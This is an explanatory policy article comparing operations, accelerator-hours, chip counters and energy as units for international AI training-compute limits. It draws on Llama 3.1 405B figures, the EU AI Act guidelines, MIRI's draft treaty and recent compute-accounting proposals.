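# Operations, accelerator-hours, chip counters or energy as the unit for international limits on AI training compute

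## What a training-compute limit measures

A training-compute limit is a legal ceiling on the amount of computing that a developer may use to train one AI model. The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a certain amount, and some proposed international agreements would forbid training above a set amount. Most drafts measure computing in arithmetic operations, but a treaty could instead use the hours that chips run, readings from counters inside the chips, or the electricity consumed. States that distrust one another would have to declare their training in some unit and let inspectors check the declaration, so a badly chosen unit could cause an agreement to fail even if every state had signed it in good faith.

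### What happens in a training run

The models at issue are large collections of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published more detailed figures for it than most developers do for their models. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step, the computers took a batch of text, used the model to predict every next token, measured how wrong the predictions were, and shifted the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For most of the run, a batch held 16 million tokens. The run took a little over a million steps, on as many as 16,384 chips working in sync.

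Developers call this main phase pre-training. A shorter phase, post-training, then teaches the model skills such as following instructions and using tools. Experts disagree about whether a limit should cover both. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, would count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the budget for its R1 model on post-training. No standard method exists yet, so a treaty would have to define its own.

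### Why agreements limit the size of the run

Governments worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and by then the agreement has already failed to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a model can do catastrophic damage merely by running, they argue, controls on training are no longer enough, and inspectors also have to control the use of models, by more invasive means. The size of a training run, by contrast, can be worked out beforehand from the developer's plans. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be confident of crossing a given threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins.

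Forecasting abilities from small trials would get around the timing problem if it were reliable, and it sometimes works. Meta's team predicted the 405B model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by extrapolating across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the prediction was only slightly too low. But Meta knew which test it wanted to predict and had older models' scores to fit the curve. An inspectorate would want forecasts for dangerous skills that small models may lack entirely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic and that the skill then appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. That may be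 right, but it doesn't help a regulator much if the harm is also all-or-nothing.

The size of a training run is not a good measure of a model's danger. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. Heim and Koessler add that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold larger training run would. They conclude that a compute threshold should be a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then be used to decide which precautions apply. Scher and colleagues want an outright ban above their threshold, along with restrictions on research into better algorithms, because the ban would otherwise weaken every year. The choice of unit matters much more for a ban, because a developer just above the threshold would have to cancel the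 run instead of completing some paperwork and an evaluation, and so would have a much stronger reason to understate its compute.

### Operations, rates and hours

An operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store fractions and very large values. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten.

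FLOP/s, despite the similar name, is a different quantity. It is the number of operations a chip or a cluster of chips can perform per second. The law article likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic) that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and it would need almost 4,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used both quantities. It set one threshold for training runs, in operations, and a separate one for computing clusters, in operations per second.

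The 312 trillion figure is the A100's peak rate, the highest speed that its datasheet lists for a given number format. The format, or precision, is the number of bits used to represent each number. Chips generally work faster with fewer bits, so a peak rate means little without its format. For the H100, which Meta used, NVIDIA lists a peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

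No large training run gets near the chips' peak rate, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a run achieves, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

An accelerator-hour is a simpler unit, equal to one accelerator assigned to a job for one hour, whether or not it is busy. During one 54-day stretch of the Llama run, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, most of them due to faulty or suspect hardware, and a chip waiting for a restart still adds to the accelerator-hour count.

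One equation ties these quantities together:

operations = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Anyone who knows three of the four quantities can work out the last.

### The limit, the report and the reading

People who argue about "the unit" often mean different things by it. The limit is the number in the treaty. The report is what the declarant (the state or company responsible for the run) writes down. The reading is an inspector's physical measurement, such as a count of chips in a hall, a value from a counter, or kilowatt-hours on a meter. Excise officers have long worked with the same distinction. Many countries tax spirits by the litre of pure alcohol, the distiller declares a volume and a strength, and the officer measures density with a hydrometer.

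The draft from Scher and colleagues also sets its training limit in one unit and enforces it by checking other things. The limit is a total number of operations, but inspectors would enforce it by locating existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and monitoring how their owners use them. If inspectors cannot observe operations, that restricts what they can measure, but it doesn't settle whether operations are the right unit for the limit. Similarly, if electricity use is a poor guide to a model's abilities, that is a reason not to write the limit in kilowatt-hours, but it is no reason to reject electricity meters as a check. A treaty can also contain limits in more than one unit. This draft separately caps the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored sites.

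As for the report, Erben and colleagues have listed what a developer should give the EU's regulator, and an international inspectorate would need much the same:

- the number and type of accelerators in each phase of training, and how long the training lasted
- the utilisation, first as a forecast and later as a measurement
- the model's architecture, including how many parameters it has and how many of them are active at once
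- the method behind the declared total, with its assumptions

The developer would have to file when it commits the chips, when training ends, and when the model is final. The Scher draft requires approval before medium-sized runs start, so for those runs the first filing would be an application. If the treaty relies on physical readings, the developer would also have to declare where the chips are.

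Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two totals for training compute, one calculated from the model's size and the amount of training data, and the other estimated from the hardware with the equation above. A large gap between the two would prompt questions. They acknowledge that neither method gives the true number. Driver settings, compilers and the chip's instruction set all affect the count, so they suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

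Chips can perform more operations in a training run than the model's mathematics requires, so an accurate chip counter and an honest calculation from the model and its data can give different totals. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling machine-learning infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. The chips reached 57.8% of their peak rate counting all the operations they performed, but 46.2% counting only those the mathematics required. A perfect counter would therefore have shown about 25% more operations than the calculation. Part of the gap came from a common memory-saving technique in which chips discard intermediate results and compute them again later. A treaty that limits operations has to specify whether the repeated ones count.

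### One run in four quantities

Meta has published enough to describe the Llama run in several units. The hours and wattage come from the *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, whose table covers all three model sizes.

| Quantity | Llama 3.1 405B | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's total for pre-training; it matches the standard formula from parameters and tokens |
| Accelerators | up to 16,384 H100s | Meta's description of its cluster |
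| Accelerator-hours | 30.84 million | Meta's model card |
| Energy | about 21.6 GWh | accelerator-hours multiplied by 700 watts |

If all 16,384 chips had run the whole time, 30.84 million accelerator-hours would have taken 78 days. The actual run probably lasted longer, because Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it.

The energy figure deserves the most suspicion because it is just the accelerator-hours multiplied by a constant, 700 watts. Meta describes that number as peak power capacity and says in the model card that it adjusted it for the data centre's overheads, but 700 watts is the H100's own rated maximum. The resulting 21.6 GWh therefore doesn't depend on what the chips actually drew. It leaves out the other processors, the network and the cooling, and it overstates the chips' own consumption whenever they ran below the maximum. Metered energy would be separate evidence about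 the run.

The operations and the hours are more informative together. The accelerator-hours come to 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate, that much time would have allowed 1.10 × 10^26 operations. Meta's total is 3.8 × 10^25, so the run achieved about 35% of the peak. (Someone who used the 8-bit peak by mistake would get 17%, and might well suspect that half the work had gone undeclared.)

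Meta itself reports a higher utilisation, between 38% and 43%. It reached 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in the stage that trained the model on very long texts. There are a few likely reasons for the gap:

- Meta's percentages describe how fast the chips worked while training was under way, whereas the hours appear to include the interruptions. The company says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the true share was close to 90%, the 35% becomes 38% or 39%.
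- The total of 3.8 × 10^25 leaves out some of the work of processing long texts. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, which by itself raises the implied utilisation to 37%.
- The model card gives the total chip time "required for training each model", and that wording leaves room for post-training, which the operations figure excludes.

The first two corrections together bring the implied utilisation to about 41%, well inside Meta's range. The published numbers are therefore probably consistent, but seeing this takes some knowledge of the run. An inspector who used only the paper's 41% and the model card's hours would calculate 4.5 × 10^25 operations, about 18% above Meta's own total, so a tolerance tight enough to catch small false declarations would have flagged this run.

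Counters inside the chips would have given another figure. It would probably have been closer to the calculated total than in the TPU example, because Meta's engineers trained on ordinary-length texts, about 95% of the data, without discarding and recomputing intermediate results.

### Three questions for any unit

The quantities can be compared on constancy, on resistance to understatement and on ease of checking.

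Constancy is whether a number in the treaty still represents the same amount of training ten years later, after several generations of chips and a move to smaller number formats. Accelerator-hours are a problem here because an H100 does about three times as much work in an hour as an A100 at their 16-bit peak rates, so 30.84 million hours could describe runs of very different sizes. Operations avoid this problem, but the treaty still has to define which operations it counts.

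A unit resists understatement if a declarant can lower the number only a little before other evidence contradicts it. A company might leave out some of its training data, claim a lower utilisation than it achieved, or run part of the work on a cluster it doesn't declare. Each of these lies lowers some of the quantities but not others. For example, leaving out data lowers the calculated operations but doesn't change how many hours the chips ran.

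How easily a limit can be checked depends on what an inspector can observe, how accurately, and how much access to the developer's secrets this requires. Almost anyone can count the chips in a hall. Confirming that a model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens rather than 20 trillion means examining records that developers guard closely. Erben and colleagues note that companies tend to treat model architecture and dataset size as more sensitive than utilisation rates. A state might agree to a limit measured in operations but refuse inspectors the records needed to verify the total.

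## The case for counting operations from the model and its data

Operations are the usual unit for a limit partly because a developer can calculate them from the size of the model and the amount of training data, without inspecting any chips. The fullest argument for using operations in an outright ban is *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team also produced the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

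### Why supporters choose operations

Nobody can measure a model's abilities in advance, so MIRI looks for a quantity that developers know beforehand and that roughly tracks ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced models that predicted text better. Compute is less closely linked to practical skills, since it correlates weakly with average scores across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict the score on any one of them.

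MIRI expects the link between compute and performance to be tighter under its treaty, which would also restrict research into better algorithms and, to some extent, better data. The known relationships between compute and performance assume that both stay fixed. But algorithms will keep improving until a treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagines happening in one to two years. At the threefold annual improvement it cites, a run of 10^24 operations would by then achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 operations does today. MIRI thinks the recent pace has been even faster, and it admits its threshold is a gamble.

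The calculation works best for forecasting, because the developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data before training begins. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach 10^24 operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens. An inspectorate could approve the run on the condition that it stops there, and the developer could hardly exceed the limit by accident. Forecasting from hardware is also possible but requires a guess about utilisation.

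Operations also track cost, so a limit mostly affects organisations with a lot of money. MIRI puts the price of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars, and Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million for 10^25. This advantage will fade if the price of computing keeps falling by a factor of about 1.35 a year, the rate Erben and colleagues use. After ten years, the $7 million run would cost about $350,000. Erben and colleagues still prefer operations to a dollar limit, which would permit larger runs every year as computing became cheaper. A dollar limit would also require agreement on whether salaries and experiments count towards a model's cost.

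A limit in operations doesn't depend on the type of chip, so it applies equally to chips not yet designed. Converting it into an amount of hardware requires extra assumptions. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the cluster size at which its treaty's monitoring would start, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. That is right if the chips run at their full 16-bit peak rate throughout, but at 40% utilisation they would need five years.

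MIRI's remaining reason is that outsiders can verify the total by monitoring chips. That favors backing the limit with hardware readings, but it gives little support for calculating the total from the model and its data, because inspectors can confirm that calculation only with records that developers want to keep secret.

The agreement among supporters is weaker evidence than it seems. MIRI adapted its list of reasons from Erben and colleagues, and Lennart Heim co-wrote both that study and an earlier paper with Koessler that makes a similar case. The supporters also want to use the count for different purposes. Heim and Koessler propose it as a first filter, which can tolerate a rough measure much better than MIRI's ban can.

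### The formula

For most language models, the calculation is a single multiplication:

C = 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter when the model trains on one token.

Training on a token starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication. The chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters.

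Then comes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. Every layer of the model needs two calculations here, each about as large as the forward pass:

- The chip multiplies the error signal by the layer's parameters to find the error signal for the layer before it. This takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, or 2N operations.
- The chip multiplies the error signal by the values that originally entered the layer, which shows how to change each parameter, and adds the result to a sum for the whole batch. This also takes 2N.

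The backward pass takes 4N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, and the forward and backward passes together take 6N. Multiplying by the number of training tokens gives the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Meta published.

The formula leaves out the adjustment of the parameters, but that happens only once per batch. In a batch of 16 million tokens, the two passes perform 96 million operations per parameter, and the adjustment adds only a few more. Erben and colleagues also ignore steps such as normalisation (rescaling values between layers), which make up a tiny share of the work.

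The same multiplication works for each phase of training separately. Erben and colleagues use it to estimate how many operations Meta used for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. They assume 1,000 tokens per example, 9,000 steps and 16,000 examples per step, and arrive at 3.5 × 10^23 operations. This is only about 1% of the pre-training total, but it is three and a half times the separate limit of 10^23 that MIRI's treaty would set for post-training. The number of examples per step is a guess because Meta didn't publish it. Outsiders' estimates can be quite uncertain when such figures are missing, although the developer can do the calculation easily.

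### When the formula needs correcting

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Parameters that a token doesn't use add no operations, so N has to be the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and activates 40 billion per token, training it takes about as many operations as training an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model on the same data. A declarant who entered the full 600 billion would overstate the total fifteenfold.

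A different correction applies when developers freeze some parameters, meaning that they leave them unchanged while training the rest. A company might do this to add image recognition to a finished language model. Frozen parameters still take part in the forward pass and still carry the error signal backwards, but nobody needs to know how to change them. They cost four operations per token instead of six. Erben and colleagues give the total as:

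C = (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

If a developer trains only 10 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the count is 4.2 × 10^23 operations, whereas the simple formula gives 6 × 10^23. The true number is lower if all the frozen layers come before the first trainable one, because the error signal then doesn't pass through them and each of their parameters takes only two operations per token. In the formula for partial training, Erben and colleagues call the trainable parameters "active", but they also use that word for the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. A treaty should use a different word for each, because confusing the two quantities could change a declared total severalfold.

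6ND leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. This step takes more work the longer the text is, so the count for a model trained on long texts should include it. As a share of 6ND, the extra work is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Attention adds 4% for texts of about 8,000 tokens, which made up 95% of its training, and 67% for the texts of about 131,000 tokens in the other 5%. The weighted average is about 7%, which brings the total to just under 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

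That agrees with the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues report from their more detailed calculation. Because their figure is close to 3.8 × 10^25, they conclude that the simple formula is good enough for most runs. That is reasonable for runs like Meta's, but both calculations start from the same parameters and tokens, so comparing them can't show how many operations the chips performed or whether a developer has declared all its data.

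The simple formula, 6ND, would also do much worse on other runs. It would have missed 40% of the operations if Meta had trained only on texts of 131,000 tokens, and almost three-quarters if the model had also been a quarter as wide. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend a detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

### How the EU uses the unit

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of a law that counts operations. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23, above which the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language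 or turn text into images or video. That classification brings lighter duties than those for systemic risk.

Both numbers are presumptions that other evidence can outweigh. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters and a lot of training data. Its draft had used 10^22, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission raised the number after deciding that the Act should not cover models like the smallest of its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had built for research.

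The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it partly because one number covers both the size of the model and the amount of data. In one of its examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but trained on eleven times as much data, and its 1.3 × 10^23 operations put it above the threshold. A measure based on parameters alone would have ranked the first model higher.

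Providers may estimate their total in either of two ways, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%:

- The hardware-based approach is the earlier equation that starts from accelerator-hours.
- The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes made during training by the operations in each pass. For large models that use all their parameters on every token, the Commission gives 6ND as an approximation.

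Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format, except that providers can leave out those that chips repeat to save memory.

Estimates based on hardware use can vary considerably with the assumed utilisation. In one of its examples, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 operations for a language model from 370,000 H100-hours, assuming 50% utilisation. At the 35% that Llama's published figures imply, the estimate would be 4.6 × 10^23. The architecture-based examples do not require a utilisation assumption, although they do depend on the declared token counts.

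The guidelines appear to contain a mistake about long texts. A footnote allows providers to use 6ND if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the text's length in tokens. Even for a text of 131,000 tokens, every modern language model meets this condition, because the threshold is only about 11,000 parameters. The comparison makes sense only if it uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. A treaty that copied the footnote would let developers skip the correction for long texts even when it is large.

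The thresholds and estimation methods don't appear to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the Act that year, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), don't involve compute, and the law firm still gives 10^23 as the current criterion. However, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act by inspecting models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

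### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. According to Erben and colleagues, she argues that the relationship between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable, that small models often outperform larger ones, and that better data and training techniques can matter more than the size of the run. She also argues that nobody has given a clear scientific justification for the 10^25 threshold or for the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US executive order, and that any fixed number will soon be out of date.

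Erben and colleagues themselves describe evidence that supports her. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data and raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 45% to 68%. The fine-tuning added only about 2% to the compute used in the original training. Performance above that level had previously seemed to require models many times larger. Erben and colleagues add that such small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones, so a good score on one test may exaggerate how far the small models have caught up.

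They reply to Hooker that a threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, regardless of its training compute. They would use the threshold only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, raise it to 10^26 operations for now, and have a regulator keep it under review. This also answers the complaint that the number is arbitrary, since it would be set to select a manageable group of models, not to mark the point where danger begins.

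This is a good defence of the EU's system but a much weaker defence of a ban, because MIRI considers it too late to designate a dangerous model after somebody has trained it. MIRI has to rely on its restrictions on research to deal with cleverer training methods. Inspectors would probably allow monitored runs to use only algorithms that existed before the treaty. If those restrictions failed, Hooker's objection would apply fully to the treaty.

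But her main point gives no reason to choose a different compute unit. In the mathematics example, fine-tuning would also have added roughly 2% to the accelerator-hours and electricity, assuming similar hardware and efficiency. None of these quantities would have measured how much the model had improved. Someone who accepts the objection should want tests of ability, or controls on research, alongside any compute limit. Switching from operations to accelerator-hours or kilowatt-hours would not solve this problem, and it would also make the limit depend on the efficiency of the chips.

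Hooker also complains that current policies don't explain how to handle new architectures and low-precision arithmetic, and this complaint does count against calculated operations in particular. Every correction to 6ND is an example of the problem, and developers will invent models that need more corrections. Erben and colleagues reply that a hardware-based estimate works for any architecture, and they recommend it as the main measurement for regulators, partly because it reveals less about a developer's methods. They accept that it can't separate one technique from another when both run on the same chips. The EU's rules exclude some kinds of computation from the total, so a regulator applying them still needs to calculate operations from the model and its data.

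## The case for counting accelerator-hours

A hardware-based estimate starts from accelerator-hours, and the case for that unit is mostly practical. Inspectors can count chips, elapsed time isn't secret, and operators already keep records of who used which chips and for how long. Accelerator-hours are also counted the same way for every training method, without the corrections that 6ND needs.

Even so, draft agreements don't state their limits in hours, and support for counting hours has so far been mainly as evidence for some other number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of them also set thresholds for computing clusters, in operations per second or, in MIRI's treaty, in H100s.

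### Why hours are easy to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to keep track of chips. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately if states granted access.

Inspectors who know how many chips a hall contains can calculate the most accelerator-hours it could supply in a given period, without seeing any of the developer's records. A hall with 16,384 chips, for example, can supply at most 393,216 accelerator-hours a day, whatever the chips are doing.

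Operators have their own reasons to record hours. Cloud companies commonly charge by the chip-hour, so when a developer rents chips, both businesses have records of the run, and the cloud company loses money if it leaves hours out. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator might need new legal powers to see the cloud company's records. When a developer owns its chips, no second business keeps records, but the developer still has to know where its money goes. Downing reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic divided an $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 by use. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. The filing gives the split in dollars, but Anthropic could hardly have produced it without records of what its chips were doing.

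Some developers publish their accelerator-hours. For two of the eight example models in its guidelines, the European Commission estimated operations from the hours given in the model card. One was an image generator that took 200,000 A100-hours to train. The 6ND formula would have been little use for that model because it is meant for language models.

Accelerator-hours also have an advantage for methods that involve search. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It ran its neural network many times to evaluate possible positions before each move, so counting only the operations that adjusted its parameters would miss much of the computation, while accelerator-hours include the search automatically.

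This helps explain why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. But a limit on training is meant to restrict how much computation the chips do, and accelerator-hours measure only how long a developer had the use of them.

### From hours to operations

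The European Commission writes the equation that links hours to operations as:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (unlike in 6ND, where it is the number of parameters), L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak rate and U is the average utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. For example, a run that uses 1,000 H100s for 10 days and 2,000 for another 20 days takes 240,000 + 960,000 = 1.2 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilisation, this comes to 1.7 × 10^24 operations. If a run uses several types of chip, the Commission averages their peak rates, weighted by the number of each.

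The formula can also convert a limit in operations into accelerator-hours. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 3.56 × 10^18 operations per hour. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations therefore equals about 281,000 H100-hours at full utilisation. At a more realistic 40%, it equals about 702,000 H100-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 H100s.

Inspectors can often tell whether a training run exceeded MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations without knowing its utilisation. A run that took fewer than 281,000 H100-hours can't have exceeded the limit with 16-bit numbers. A run that took more than 1.4 million hours almost certainly did, because staying under the limit would have required utilisation below 20%, the bottom of the usual range for language models. The Llama run took 22 times as long as 1.4 million hours, so inspectors could tell that it was far above the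 limit without knowing its utilisation. Runs between 281,000 and 1.4 million hours are harder to judge, because the answer depends on their utilisation.

### What a limit in hours would permit

If a treaty stated its limit in H100-hours, its drafters would have to assume some level of utilisation. Suppose they want to stop runs above 10^24 operations. The table shows how large a run each limit would allow, depending on the utilisation the developer achieves.

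| Utilisation achieved | Operations allowed by 281,000 hours (assumes 100%) | Operations allowed by 702,000 hours (assumes 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 40% | 4 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 60% | 6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

No developer could exceed 10^24 operations within the limit of 281,000 hours, since none can do better than full utilisation. But every developer will fall short of full utilisation in practice, and so would reach the limit well before 10^24 operations. Those with less experience, less reliable chips or slower networks would complete the fewest operations. States with younger AI industries would probably object that the treaty allowed them fewer operations than their rivals.

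The limit of 702,000 hours is fair to the average developer but lets an efficient one train a model with 50% more operations than the drafters intended. It also gives developers a new reason to improve their efficiency, because higher utilisation makes the largest legal run bigger. Under a limit in operations, higher utilisation makes a run cheaper and faster but doesn't change how large it can legally be.

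Whatever utilisation drafters assume when setting the limit, a developer at 60% gets three times as many operations as one at 20%. Drafters could assume 60%, the top of the usual range, which gives a limit of about 468,000 hours. A developer would then need unusually high utilisation to exceed 10^24 operations, while one with average utilisation could reach 6.7 × 10^23.

A treaty could also presume full utilisation unless the developer proves that it achieved less. That would be fairer, and developers who wanted to protect their secrets could accept the stricter presumption. But the limit would then be in operations, with accelerator-hours as the default evidence.

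### Why the EU study prefers hardware-based measurement

Erben and colleagues use hours in much this way. They prefer hardware-based measurement for regulators, but they use it to estimate operations and don't propose a limit in hours.

Hardware-based measurement is simple to apply, works for any training technique, and keeps developers' methods private. Erben and colleagues add that a regulator could roughly check the measurement using public information about a developer's computing capacity and some help from its cloud provider.

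They would let developers report the total running time, the average number of chips taking part and the average utilisation instead of a log from every chip. Individual logs would be unwieldy because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

By contrast, the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts both methods but considers a calculation from the architecture more precise and often preferable. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. The calculation is better for a developer's own use because the developer knows its architecture and token count exactly, but a regulator that can't see those details gains nothing from the extra precision.

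The two methods usually give similar answers. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, in which the estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. They recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure, which falls closer to the lower one. If a developer's estimates were 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, the ordinary average would be exactly 10^26, the threshold they recommend, but the harmonic mean would be 9.6 × 10^25, just below it. The harmonic mean therefore favors developers, and the drafters of a ban would have little reason to adopt it.

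The utilisation figure in the hardware-based method may not be independent of the calculation it is supposed to check. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens a run processes per second, divided by the most that the chips could process with that model. Working out this maximum requires the number of operations per token, which for most language models is six times the number of parameters. When a developer puts this utilisation figure into C = N × L × H × U, the number of chips and their peak rate cancel out, leaving operations per token multiplied by tokens, which is 6ND again. A regulator who accepts the developer's figure is therefore trusting the same records that the 6ND calculation uses. The hours are separate evidence, and so is a utilisation figure from another source, such as a counter on the chip.

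Hours also work poorly with rules that exclude some kinds of computing. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could run the excluded work on separate chips, although this might slow down training. Separate chips wouldn't work for calculations repeated to save memory, which the EU lets developers leave out, because these happen in the middle of each training step. If a developer trains its model on the output of another company's model, which it can reach only over the internet, it has no record of how many hours that company's chips ran.

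### Accounting for every hour

Inspectors must do more than measure declared runs, because a state could train a banned model on chips that it said were doing something else. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do and inspectors verify the entries, for instance by rerunning some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified hours are too few for a banned run.

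The lower the limit, the more of a site's chip-hours inspectors have to account for. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. To rule out a single run of 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them. A limit of 10^26 operations would be much easier to enforce, because almost a third of the site's hours could go unexplained without being enough for a banned run, even at full utilisation. In both cases, the allowance for unexplained hours has to cover all of a state's sites together, because developers can spread one run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that, with most ways of identifying what a chip is doing, it is difficult to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a banned run.

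Two proposals from November 2026 apply similar accounting to whole companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they divide their computing between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow AI development. Lifland argues that companies could evade almost any restriction, including a requirement to get approval for training runs, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones.

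Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned this idea into a procedure a week later. Each company would keep a database of all its computing in GPU-hours, with an entry for every job. The entry gives the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible, and the other details depend on the type of work:

- A research job needs links to its code and datasets, to any jobs it started and to the AI agent that launched it, if there was one.
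- An entry for serving customers records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used for training. It includes the transcript unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep its data.
- A job that monitors other AI systems links to the work it was monitoring.

In one of their illustrations, a research entry covers 96,000 hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and lists the engineer, training script and dataset.

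The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. About every two weeks, the company would publish each category's share of the converted hours, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to carry legal penalties as soon as possible.

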